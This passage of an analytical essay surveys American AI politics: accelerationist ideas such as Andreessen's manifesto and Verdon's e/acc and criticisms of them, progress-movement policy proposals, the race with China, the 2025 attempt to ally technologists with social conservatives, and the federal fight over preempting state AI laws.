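Andreessen has changed his emphasis since 2023 but has not disowned the manifesto. His firm reissued a conversation about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, on January 1, 2026. The manifesto had predicted an "intelligence takeoff," but in a 2026 interview, summarized in Developments Today's *Peter Yang on Small Teams, Coding Agents*, he argued that both AI utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast, because eight billion people make the world messy. If he is right, many of the lives he expects AI to save will not be saved soon, whatever regulators do. In June he told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that many of the biggest barriers to progress are regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure (Andreessen and Girishankar 2026, *Beyond P(doom)*). He can now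 press the point as a member of the council, led by Sacks and Kratsios, that advises Trump.

### Effective accelerationism

According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it. The name plays on effective altruism. In December 2023 Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a former Google quantum computing engineer. His startup Extropic had raised about $14 million to develop a new kind of AI chip, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). Andreessen put the Beff Jezos account first on the list of "patron saints" that closes his manifesto.

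Verdon's theory starts from physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he argued roughly as follows:

1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more energy and disperses it. The physicist Jeremy England called this dissipative adaptation.
2. The universe therefore makes futures in which matter captures more energy exponentially more likely.
3. Life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of this tendency, and each finds and uses energy in new ways.
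4. Central control suppresses the variety that these systems need in order to adapt.
5. People should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

The claim about likely futures asks too much of the physics. Verdon relies on a result called the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares the chance that a small system goes through some change with the chance that it goes through the same change backward:

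P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(W/kT)

W is the energy put in beyond the minimum that the change requires, T is the temperature and k is a constant of nature. The more energy a change wastes, the less likely it is to undo itself, which is why a broken glass does not reassemble. But the theorem does not predict which of many possible changes will happen. England proposed that matter driven by an energy source will often settle into states that absorb energy well. This hypothesis is about particular physical systems and does not predict that a large economy is more probable than a small one. In *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who works with thermodynamics found no connection between its second law and a mission to speed up technology.

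Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow. Critics say that Verdon derives an "ought" from an "is." He describes what the universe tends to do and concludes that people should help, without showing that the tendency is good. A reader commenting on the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that she die and return her nutrients to the soil. The doctor could be right about the nutrients and still have no reason to withhold treatment.

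According to a critic in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, Verdon's followers reply that fighting the universe is pointless because people will lose. This changes the argument from ethics to prudence. But if the outcome is inevitable, nobody needs a movement to bring it about, and if people can delay or prevent it, they need to know whether it is worth having.

A more promising defense comes from *The Beginning and the End* (2013), a book unconnected to e/acc in which the philosopher Clément Vidal explored an ethics based on energy use. He observed that David Hume, the usual authority for the is-ought gap, mainly objected to writers who move from "is" to "ought" without justification. An accelerationist can supply the justification by adding a premise, for example that more intelligence in the universe is better than less. This makes the argument valid, but its moral content comes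 entirely from the added premise, and the physics only shows how to get more of what the accelerationist already values.

Some accusations against Verdon are unfair. In a debate with Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, Verdon explained his liking for friendship by saying that evolution had built it into humans, and Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought." *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos*, a post about the debate, reasonably replies that explaining where a preference comes from is different from claiming that its origin makes it right. But the notes do more than explain where a preference comes from, and the criticism of them stands. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) repeats their reasoning. It calls the growth of complex systems one of the "physical imperatives of the universe" and answers the question of whether to halt it with "an unequivocal no."

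Verdon's argument against central control can be made without the thermodynamics. He argues that regulators work with simple models of a complicated society, that their information arrives late and distorted, and that one corrupt or mistaken official at the top can mislead everyone below. He also cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which is roughly that the more a population varies in fitness, the faster natural selection raises its average fitness. By analogy, an economy with many competing experiments should improve faster than one in which officials permit a few. The analogy is reasonable for ordinary products, because a failed startup costs its investors some money and the rest of the economy carries on. But selection improves a population by removing its failures, so the argument gives no guidance where one failure could remove the whole population. AI safety researchers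 think advanced AI may be such a case.

Verdon and Andreessen also disagree about the place of human beings. Andreessen insists that machines work for people and calls the union of technology and markets perhaps the most pro-human thing there is. In his notes, Verdon professes "no particular allegiance" to biological life. He expects intelligence to move into other materials to spread through space, and he thinks even transhumanists are too attached to the human form. A religious conservative who could tolerate Andreessen's manifesto would have much stronger reasons to reject Verdon's view.

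In April 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Buterin defends a rival position called d/acc. According to a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, he wants to accelerate more carefully so that nobody concentrates power or loses control of AI. By the time of the debate, e/acc had lost most of its momentum. *The slow death of the accelerationist* (2026) argues that the movement faded because AI became ordinary, and enthusiasm for it no longer set anyone apart. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that e/acc had wanted an unregulated technology industry and largely got one.

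### The progress movement

Collison and Cowen argued in a 2019 essay that universities had no field devoted to studying why science and living standards advance quickly in some places and periods and slowly in others. They proposed one, "progress studies," and compared it to medicine because it would aim to treat as well as to understand. The essay made no claim about the will of the universe, and the program leaves open whether any particular technology should be developed faster.

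Jason Crawford, who founded the nonprofit Roots of Progress, gave the movement much of its philosophy. He treats safety as a product of progress. Cities became healthier when engineers built sewers, and driving became safer when they designed better cars and roads. He calls his outlook "solutionism," which means admitting that problems are real and expecting to solve them through effort. On this view, research that makes AI safer is a form of progress, not opposition to technology.

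The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank, applied similar thinking to policy in its submission on the AI Action Plan. It wanted to build as urgently as Andreessen does, but it usually attached conditions.

| Subject | What would speed things up | The condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, with fast permits and help with financing | Companies must protect their models against hackers backed by foreign states |
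| Open-source models | Federal prizes and free hosting | Models with dangerous abilities in hacking or biotechnology stay out of adversaries' hands |
| Chip exports | Lighter limits on chips with features that hinder smuggling or misuse | Tighter limits on other chips |

The institute justified the security condition by pointing to a market failure. AI companies are racing one another, so a company that spends enough to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind competitors that do not. Each company therefore spends too little, although all of them, and the public, would be better off if everyone spent more. Andreessen's manifesto does not allow for this problem, because it treats competition as what disciplines companies. The institute also wanted the government to fund work that the market neglects, including a project as ambitious as the Human Genome Project to find out how AI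 models process information, and a pilot data center that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable states.

The submission also proposed that the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, test American and foreign models for abilities relevant to national security, such as helping to make biological weapons, and report to senior security officials. It did not propose a power to license models or block their release. It focused mainly on misuse, theft and sabotage by adversaries, so an AI safety researcher worried about losing control of AI would find it incomplete.

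The section on chips covers details such as an exception to the export rules that let many foreign companies each buy up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license. The institute calculated that a smuggler with 60 shell companies could import about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold. It proposed a much lower cap for firms in suspected smuggling hubs, which could buy more if the chips were able to report their location. It also wanted to stop Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the existing rules. The H20 was worse than Nvidia's H100 for training a model but about 20 percent faster at running one. The Trump administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer, the outcome Sacks and Huang favored.

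National conservatives would also object to the submission's proposal to recruit foreign AI researchers aggressively, with faster visas and a program modeled on Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the United States after the Second World War. The institute pointed out that immigrants had founded 66 percent of the top American AI startups. Because national conservatives put the nation first, they may see that figure as a reason to train more Americans.

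### Dean Ball

Nicastro counts Dean Ball among the techno-optimists, but Ball's views are closer to the institute's than to Verdon's. He opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Later that year, he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who fears an AI takeover, called for whistleblower protections and urged companies to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety plans. In 2025 he proposed that the government authorize private bodies to set safety standards and check that developers meet them. Developers who chose to join one would get protection from some lawsuits. Ball has consistently aimed to inform the public and build expertise before officials write detailed rules for a technology that is still changing.

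Kokotajlo agrees on disclosure but disagrees about how much the government should control. In Boeree's *Anti-Debate*, the two debated whether to regulate AI or leave it to markets and chief executives, and each also had to make the best case for the other's view.

Ball co-wrote the AI Action Plan and then worked at the Foundation for American Innovation. In July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) described him as a vocal critic of both the AI industry and the government. According to *OpenAI Taps Trump's Former AI Adviser For New Strategy Role* (2026), his team's subjects include catastrophic risk, effects on the labor market and recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build better AI). His taking the job suggests that he doesn't think these risks are imaginary. *Dean Ball*, a profile by the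 Revolving Door Project, which tracks moves between government and business, says the team will also work on OpenAI's internal governance and on proposals for legislation. Ball remains a fellow at the foundation, so he now writes about AI policy while working for a company with a large stake in it.

### Competition with China

Andreessen, the Institute for Progress and the AI Action Plan all appeal to competition with autocracies, especially China. The argument is that AI will determine which countries have economic and military power, that China will keep building whatever the United States does, and that an American slowdown would therefore let an authoritarian government take the lead. Supporters think that would be worse than the risks of building fast. *The Future Cannot Be Paused*, a newsletter's account of a conversation with Andreessen's partner Ben Horowitz, adds that commercial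 incentives make a pause impossible anyway.

This is the accelerationists' most persuasive argument for conservatives. A nationalist who dislikes Silicon Valley may still prefer it to the Chinese Communist Party, and can do so without trusting markets or believing in the will of the universe.

The main objection is that nobody has defined what winning the race means. Leicht found four different ideas of victory among Republicans, and people close to Andreessen's firm have since offered more. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told a16z that the United States must have the best models and the largest market share. Anne Neuberger, a partner at the firm, said that winning depends on whether the world chooses to use American technology, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official,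 argues that several races are under way, and that the United States has a meaningful lead by some measures while China is close behind or ahead by others.

If the race has no finish line, nobody can say when the United States is far enough ahead to slow down. Whether its lead is six months or three years, China might catch up, so there is still a reason to hurry. Supporters can reply that a military lead is worth having even if the competition never ends. They can also argue that recursive self-improvement might make a small early lead permanent. That would be a finish line of sorts, but it would come just when AI safety researchers expect AI to be hardest to control. This second argument therefore supports getting ahead and then giving up part of the lead to work on safety. Export controls can help because they slow China without requiring American companies to take more risks.

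Other critics doubt that China would race ahead regardless. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, called that belief "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) contrasts American AI, driven by private investment, with Chinese AI, driven by state planning, and concludes that talk of a race oversimplifies what each country wants. Different goals make a deal easier to imagine, but China might still not accept one.

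The claim that companies could never agree to slow down became harder to defend in September 2026. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) recounted that Amodei asked the whole industry to pace itself, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day. Huang, whose company sells chips to all of them, had dissented two days earlier. The companies wanted the government to make the slowdown binding on everyone, but neither Washington nor Beijing took up the idea.

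## The attempt in 2025 to ally technologists with social conservatives

The people who wanted to build AI fast had money and, after January 2025, government posts, but they had far fewer votes than social conservatives, many of whom thought technology had already harmed families. In the weeks around Trump's return to office, people on both sides described how the two groups could work together. They disagreed about what threatened the family, so they expected different things from government.

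### Boyle's alliance against the state

Katherine Boyle co-founded American Dynamism, the part of Andreessen Horowitz that backs startups it considers important to the national interest. The idea began as a meme and became a $600 million fund, according to the firm's *American Dynamism*. On February 24, 2025, Boyle gave a speech in Washington that Tablet magazine later published as "The Great Tech–Family Alliance."

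Boyle said that "all of history is a war between the family and the state." She argued that authoritarian governments attack the family first, and that the state had been winning for decades. Industry had drawn parents out of the home, she said, and the world wars had destroyed families while making states stronger. She called the family the greatest decentralized authority. Since the early internet also prized decentralization, she thought the technology industry belonged on the family's side. Her model was the Cold War coalition of business owners, social conservatives and foreign policy hawks, who had a common enemy but little else in common.

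She wanted technology to help parents, especially mothers, earn a living at home. She also wanted AI to provide a patient and knowledgeable tutor for every child, which would make education cheaper and give parents more control over it. And she hoped that online media would raise the status of having children.

The Nerd Reich's *Tech Elites vs. Government*, a hostile commentary that quotes the speech at length, objects that factory owners, not governments, took parents out of the home. It adds that employers are the main opponents of remote work today, and that Elon Musk has called it "morally wrong." The objection is a serious problem for Boyle because remote work was her most practical proposal, and the state is not blocking it.

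After the speech, Ari Schulman, who edits The New Atlantis, asked Boyle whether she was telling social conservatives that they had been wrong to treat technology as the villain for fifteen years. Boyle answered that critics worried too much about digital technology, including AI, and too little about biological technology, which she attributed to the biotech industry and not to Silicon Valley, according to The New Atlantis' *Look at what technologists do, not what they say*. That distinction is hard to maintain because, as Christine Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute noted in a reply in The New Atlantis, the embryo-screening company Orchid is a Silicon Valley business.

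Rosen also checked Boyle's examples. Boyle had praised Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, as a way for mothers to run a business from home. About 86 percent of its sellers are women, but the average seller makes less than $3,000 a year, and only about a quarter of the shops succeed as full-time businesses. Boyle's firm had also put $150 million into Roblox, a gaming platform on which nearly half the users are 13 or younger. Rosen thought such investments were better evidence of the firm's priorities than a speech.

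The two sides are more evenly matched on tutors. Boyle cited a 1984 finding by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom that the average student with a personal tutor did better than about 98 percent of students in an ordinary class. Rosen replied that Bloom's tutors were human and a bot cannot offer the same relationship. But a 2011 review by the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn found that the better computer tutors of the time raised scores almost as much as human tutors did, though neither came near Bloom's result. Boyle may therefore be right about test scores, even if a bot cannot replace a child's relationship with a teacher.

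### "A Future for the Family"

Four weeks before Boyle spoke, a group of conservative scholars and policy experts published their own program, *A Future for the Family*, in First Things. Its five authors were Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Brad Littlejohn and Clare Morell of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, Jon Askonas of the Catholic University of America, and Emma Waters of the Heritage Foundation. The 28 signers included Yoram Hazony, Utah governor Spencer Cox, Heritage president Kevin Roberts, the Southern Baptist leader Albert Mohler and Rosen. Angelus News reported that the sponsors included family groups and the AI-friendly Foundation for American Innovation.

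The authors welcomed innovation but wrote that "the market has failed to produce a technological order that uplifts the family." They blamed designers who had served armies, bureaucracies and corporations without considering the effect on homes. Their ten principles cover the following ground:

- **Life and death.** Medicine should treat chronic disease instead of pursuing radical life extension, and should not hasten death. Technology should support women's natural ability to have children and not bypass it.
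- **Sex and childhood.** Governments should protect people from violent pornography, deepfakes, AI sexual companions and sex robots. Schools should take screens out of the center of the classroom, and companies should answer for products that exploit children.
- **Ownership and control.** People should own their data, have the right to repair their devices, and be able to live without a smartphone.
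- **Work.** Policy should favor tools that make workers more skilled over tools that replace them, and should balance the pace of automation with help for the industries it hits hardest. Families should find it easier to earn a living at home.
- **Ambition.** The country should send people into space again and use technology to restore wild land in the West.

*Technology for the American Family*, published in National Affairs, calls for a "re-functionalized household," a home where people again do productive work together. The idea responds to the Industrial Revolution, which moved much of that work out of the home. The essay asks for technology that supports this kind of work and gives people more control over their family lives.

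Boyle could accept the statement's sections on home-based work and space travel. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the statement's sponsors, hosted her that April on its podcast, The Dynamist, in the episode *Tech and the Family*. But most of the other principles require legislation, and in her speech she cast the state as the family's enemy. The statement and the speech therefore differ more on the remedy than on the goal.

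The First Things article also offered a test for new technology, supporting technology that supplements a human good and opposing technology that substitutes for it. The test is easy to apply to a sex robot but hard to apply to an AI tutor, which might supplement a parent while replacing a teacher. It also does not address the loss of control that AI safety researchers fear. The article mentioned AI by name once, in the item about sexual companions.

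### Vance as a member of both tribes

JD Vance, a Catholic populist and former technology investor, was the obvious person to hold the coalition together. On February 11, 2025, he told a summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he opposed excessive regulation and promised a "pro-worker growth path" on which AI would "never replace human beings." The Blaze's *JD Vance vows to implement an 'America First' approach to AI* reported that workers would have "a seat at the table" when officials made AI policy.

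UnHerd described the speech as a balancing act among accelerationists, China hawks and populists, and judged that the accelerationists had the most influence on policy. The biggest technology companies had spent a record $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024, while the populists were vocal in public but barely present in policymaking.

Vance made the fuller argument on March 18 at a conference run by Andreessen Horowitz. In his *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), he called himself "a proud member of both tribes" and said that the conflict between them rested on a mistake. He reasoned as follows:

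1. New technology makes workers more productive, and higher productivity raises their wages.
2. Rich countries assumed they could design products at home and make them abroad. But places that make things also learn to design them, so the United States lost some of its ability to innovate along with its factories.
3. Cheap labor, whether from offshoring or from immigration, lets companies avoid the trouble of innovating.
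4. Workers and innovators therefore have the same enemy, which is globalization's appetite for cheap labor.

Vance proposed tariffs, strict immigration enforcement, cheaper energy, lower taxes and less regulation. He also acknowledged that work matters for more than income. He recalled asking a chief executive at a Silicon Valley dinner in 2016 or 2017 what would give people purpose once they lost their jobs. The man answered, "Digital, fully immersive gaming," and Vance's wife texted him under the table that they had to leave.

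Vance cited the automated teller machine as evidence that technology helps workers. People in the 1970s expected it to eliminate bank tellers, but he said that more people now work in customer service in finance than when it appeared. The economist James Bessen has explained that the machines reduced the number of tellers each branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. But teller jobs have declined since about 2010, as customers started banking on their phones and visiting branches less. The example supports Vance's claim for cases where a machine takes over part of a job and demand for the rest grows, but it does not show that demand always grows.

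Vance's third step has another problem. He observed that higher wages at McDonald's lead to more ordering kiosks, and thought it good for companies to innovate when they cannot get cheap labor. If workers are scarce, kiosks do jobs that nobody is available to do. But an AI system that does an accountant's work for a fraction of the salary is itself cheap labor, which tariffs and border enforcement will not keep out.

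The political scientist Henry Farrell replied in *The reactionary right is not a monolith* (2025) that Vance was trying to join two movements with opposing aims. One is integralism, whose supporters, some of them Catholics, believe government should promote a common good derived from Christian natural law. The other is right-accelerationism, whose supporters want unrestrained innovation and the freedom to leave any society they dislike. Farrell took Vance's repeated denials of a conflict as evidence that the conflict was urgent.

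Farrell also disputed that the two groups had a common enemy. A 2019 study by David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra found that 87 percent of technology entrepreneurs supported free trade agreements and 56 percent wanted more immigration. Most also hoped labor unions would lose influence. Farrell argued that AI companies could justify their valuations only by replacing workers on a large scale.

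The survey is good evidence about the industry in general, but it predates the move to the right by many of the industry's leaders, so it may not describe the founders who joined Trump. Farrell's contrast also fits the extremes better than the coalition as a whole. The signers of the First Things statement included Patrick Deneen, a critic of liberalism, but also Ramesh Ponnuru of National Review and Yuval Levin of the American Enterprise Institute, neither of whom is trying to establish a religious state.

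Farrell's best point is that Vance never said which kinds of innovation help workers. Some economists argue that governments can steer technology toward tools that make workers more valuable. The First Things article called for such steering, while Vance in March seemed to assume that innovation would make workers more valuable without it.

### An industry that serves the nation

Alex Karp, the chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska published *The Technological Republic* in February 2025. They argued that the American software industry had lost its purpose. Engineers had once helped the government build missiles and atomic bombs, but the best of their successors made apps for sharing photos and delivering food, and many refused to work with the military. Review of Democracy's *America's Discontent with Democracy* (2025) says that the engineers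 most able to help with AI-driven warfare are also the most reluctant to do so. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, cites Google, whose employees forced it to drop its work for the Pentagon.

Karp and Zamiska wanted the industry to rebuild its relationship with government and direct its work toward national needs, including the AI arms race. Their case was partly moral. Nadia Schadlow writes in a review that they defended the nation-state and warned against a "thin version of collective identity" that gives people no direction. They thought companies should be willing to judge what is worth making as well as what will sell.

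National conservatives have more reason to like Karp and Zamiska's argument than Andreessen's manifesto, because it puts technology at the service of a particular country. But their call for a closer union between the industry and the state conflicts with Boyle's proposal that the industry side with the family against the state. Boyle's position was awkward, since many American Dynamism companies hope to sell to the government.

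In The New Atlantis, John Ehrett found the book's argument appealing but self-serving, since closer ties between government and software companies benefit Palantir. He also thought "national interest" was too flexible to guide anyone. In practice it had let technology companies do what they wanted, and the government could redefine it at will, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed. The first objection is a reason for suspicion but does not refute the argument. The second is more damaging, because the proposal depends on someone defining the national interest well.

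### Thiel and the Antichrist

Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, tried to give Christians a religious reason to oppose slowing technology. He made the argument in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat and in lectures in San Francisco that autumn. Field's *Furious Minds* lists Thiel as a donor to Trump, Vance and the national conservative movement.

Thiel accepts that nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could cause a catastrophe. But he thinks people who are frightened enough will demand a world government, because nothing less could control these dangers everywhere. Such a government would have to watch every laboratory and large computer, and nobody could escape it by moving abroad. Thiel compares it to the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world before the end of history. Older novels about the Antichrist never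 explained how he persuaded everyone to submit, and Thiel believes constant talk of catastrophe would persuade them. He cites Saint Paul's warning that people will be saying "peace and safety" when destruction comes. In the lectures he named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of an Antichrist figure.

The political part of this argument does not depend on the theology. Nick Bostrom, who takes the risk of extinction very seriously, wrote in 2019 that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, preventing it might require effective global governance and extremely intrusive surveillance. Thiel is right that this would be dangerous, but his argument is weak against safety measures that don't require a world government, such as protecting whistleblowers or testing models before release. Countries have also limited nuclear weapons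 by treaty while remaining independent.

Douthat asked Thiel whether he was building tools for the Antichrist, since a world ruler would find Palantir's software useful. Thiel denied it. The question is fair, because a person who fears total surveillance has reason to worry about who makes it possible.

The theological part is weaker. In the New Testament, the word "antichrist" appears only in the letters of John, where it means someone who denies Christ. The idea of a world ruler comes mainly from the beast in Revelation. Catholic teaching also allows for some forms of world authority. Pope Benedict XVI called for one in 2009 to deal with problems such as disarmament and migration. He wanted it to be limited by law and by subsidiarity, the principle that higher authorities should support families and local bodies without taking over what these can do themselves.

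Thiel also borrows the idea of the *katechon*, a mysterious power in one of Paul's letters that holds back the Antichrist. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party, had used it to justify strong states. The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, whose work on Schmitt influenced Thiel, had criticized Schmitt's use of the idea decades before Thiel took it up. In Palaver's view, such a power uses violence to hold back violence, which is not what the Gospels ask of Christians. A believer who agrees with him may still dislike world government, but has no religious duty to build AI quickly in order to prevent it.

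### Whether the alliance had to fail

By the summer of 2026, Ehrett considered the alliance dead and called its collapse "inevitable." Its most ambitious project had been the Department of Government Efficiency, which sent technologists into federal agencies to cut and modernize them. A year later, he wrote, technology companies were setting the administration's priorities. Access to abortion pills had expanded, online gambling was spreading, and officials kept trying to stop states from regulating AI. Nobody in charge could explain what people who lost their jobs to AI should do. Ehrett had met an investor who predicted a flood of small businesses using AI but could name only replacements for call centers when asked for an example.

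Ehrett attributed the failure to a disagreement about what a person is. He used Thomas Sowell's term "constrained vision" for the view that people have limited abilities, live in a particular place and family, and need the traditions of that place and family to give their lives direction. He thought AI encouraged the opposite view. Young people may see no reason to listen to their elders if a machine can answer any question, or to practice a skill if a machine can perform any skill. Earlier fashions such as virtual worlds and blockchain had raised similar issues but faded before anyone had to settle them.

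Sowell's idea does not separate the two sides as neatly as Ehrett needs. In *A Conflict of Visions* (1987), Sowell used "constrained" for the belief that human selfishness and ignorance are permanent, so societies should rely on institutions that work with flawed people. Markets are one of his main examples, along with law and tradition. Andreessen, who distrusts central planners, can therefore claim the constrained vision too, as he does in his manifesto. He accepts that officials' knowledge is limited but rejects limits on what technology should change. The disagreement Ehrett has found is real, but people who agree with Sowell can take either side of it.

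A coalition can survive deep disagreement, and City Journal had argued in the fall of 2025 that the right had faced such a disagreement before. In the early 1960s the writer Frank Meyer defended "fusionism," an alliance of libertarians, who cared most about freedom, and traditionalists, who cared most about virtue and order. The two groups often disliked each other. The traditionalist Russell Kirk disdained libertarians, and Friedrich Hayek titled an essay "Why I Am Not a Conservative." Yet opposition to communism and the left held their alliance together for decades.

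City Journal thought technologists and populists could likewise unite against "woke progressivism". Populists would bring votes, and technologists would bring wealth and capable leaders. AI could also serve conservative ends by providing parents with lessons in classical subjects or by making films cheap enough to compete with Hollywood. In return, the industry would have to accept reasonable legal limits, and the magazine conceded that a ban on state AI laws with no federal rules to replace them had gone too far. It also suggested parental controls, along with open-source software and a right to repair devices, both of which were already in the First Things statement.

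This history counts against calling the coalition's failure "inevitable." Most of Ehrett's evidence shows that social conservatives lost policy fights, which would also be expected if the technologists had more money and better access to Trump. The coalition may have failed because social conservatives got too little from it, and better terms might have saved it. The administration never seriously tried the bargain that City Journal described, so the coalition's failure in 2025 does not show that the bargain could not work.

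City Journal's case has a weakness too, because Meyer's partners agreed on their enemy and the alliance's proponents in 2025 did not. Boyle named the state, Vance named cheap labor and City Journal named progressivism. A populist who thinks the AI companies are the main threat will not accept any of these as a reason to ally with those companies.

Ehrett's argument is strongest on reproduction. Six days before Boyle's speech, Trump signed his order on IVF, which divided pronatalists. Reason (2025) reported that traditionalists, who want couples to welcome the children they conceive naturally, were wary of the reproductive technologies that Silicon Valley pronatalists love. Religion Watch's *Uneasy marriage between high-tech and religious traditionalism?* reports that Nathan Pinkoski, who had signed the First Things statement, predicted an uneasy alliance for the same reason. Technologists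 give up very little by offering parents better controls on a child's phone, but they have no comparable concession to offer people who believe that a clinic kills a human being when it discards an embryo.

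## The fight over state AI laws and the power of technology companies

By 2025 several states required some of the protections that conservatives wanted for children and workers. In May of that year, House Republicans added a moratorium to Trump's tax and spending bill that would have barred states and cities from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI for ten years. The fight that followed is good evidence of what conservatives mean when they say that technology companies have too much power. Beyond the companies' size, most objected that a handful of firms were making decisions about children, speech and work, and that Washington was about to restrain the officials most willing to overrule those firms.

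### The ten-year moratorium

Republican governors had signed several of the laws at stake. A 2024 Tennessee law protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Utah requires some businesses to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and regulates chatbots that offer mental health support. In June 2025, nine days before the Senate voted on the moratorium, Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed a law against AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully.

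Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority but only if its provisions affect the federal budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. The two sides disagreed about how much money states could lose. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the Senate version would have denied states that regulated AI access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. In the Senate Commerce Committee statement *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said it put $42 billion in rural broadband grants at risk. A state could easily give up its share of the smaller fund to keep its laws, but few rural states could afford to lose the broadband money.

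According to Cantwell's statement, the opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and the Heritage Foundation. Hawley argued that federalism meant letting states try different rules, and Bannon used his podcast to rally listeners against the provision. Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium* reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the House bill, warned that she would oppose it if the Senate sent it back with the moratorium still in it. Axios (2025) reported that Republican senators objected both to losing their own states' laws and to the threat to internet grants.

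Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a longtime critic of the technology companies, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name or likeness. But the exemptions applied only if a law did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and a company could have argued that almost any serious rule did. Blackburn withdrew from the deal within about a day, saying the text could let large technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives." She then joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

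The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep the moratorium. The vote shows that preemption could not pass in that form, but even Cruz voted against the moratorium, so the margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the five-year version had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Inside Privacy noted that the rest of the bill passed the Senate by 51 to 50, with Vance breaking the tie, so a few unhappy Republicans had great leverage. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that some conservatives had been uncomfortable voting for the bill with the moratorium in it.

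### The December 2025 order

Republican leaders tried that autumn to put preemption into the annual defense bill and failed again. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump directed federal agencies to pressure the states in other ways.

| Method | What the order directed | Main legal limit |
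|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | A Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | A court must agree that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution |
| Broadband grants | No remaining "non-deployment" money, meaning funds not needed to build networks, for states with "onerous" AI laws | Only as far as existing federal law allows |
| Other grants | Agencies consider requiring states not to pass or enforce conflicting laws | Congress must have left the agency room to add conditions |
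| Reporting rules | The Federal Communications Commission considers a national disclosure standard that overrides state ones | The commission needs authority over AI models, which Congress has not clearly given it |
| Consumer protection | The Federal Trade Commission explains when a state law forces AI to deceive people | A policy statement does not bind courts |

One of the order's legal theories is that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate commerce outside the state. That argument is hard to win in court. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs even though nearly all the pork sold in California comes from farms elsewhere.

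The order also directed White House officials to draft legislation for Congress setting a national standard that would override conflicting state laws. The draft could not override state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. This exemption covered only the draft legislation, so nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. Supporters could still cite the exemption as proof that Trump had listened to Blackburn's side.

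The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In April the department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on "algorithmic discrimination," the only state law that the order criticizes by name. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May, so the suit did little to settle the limits of federal power over state AI laws.

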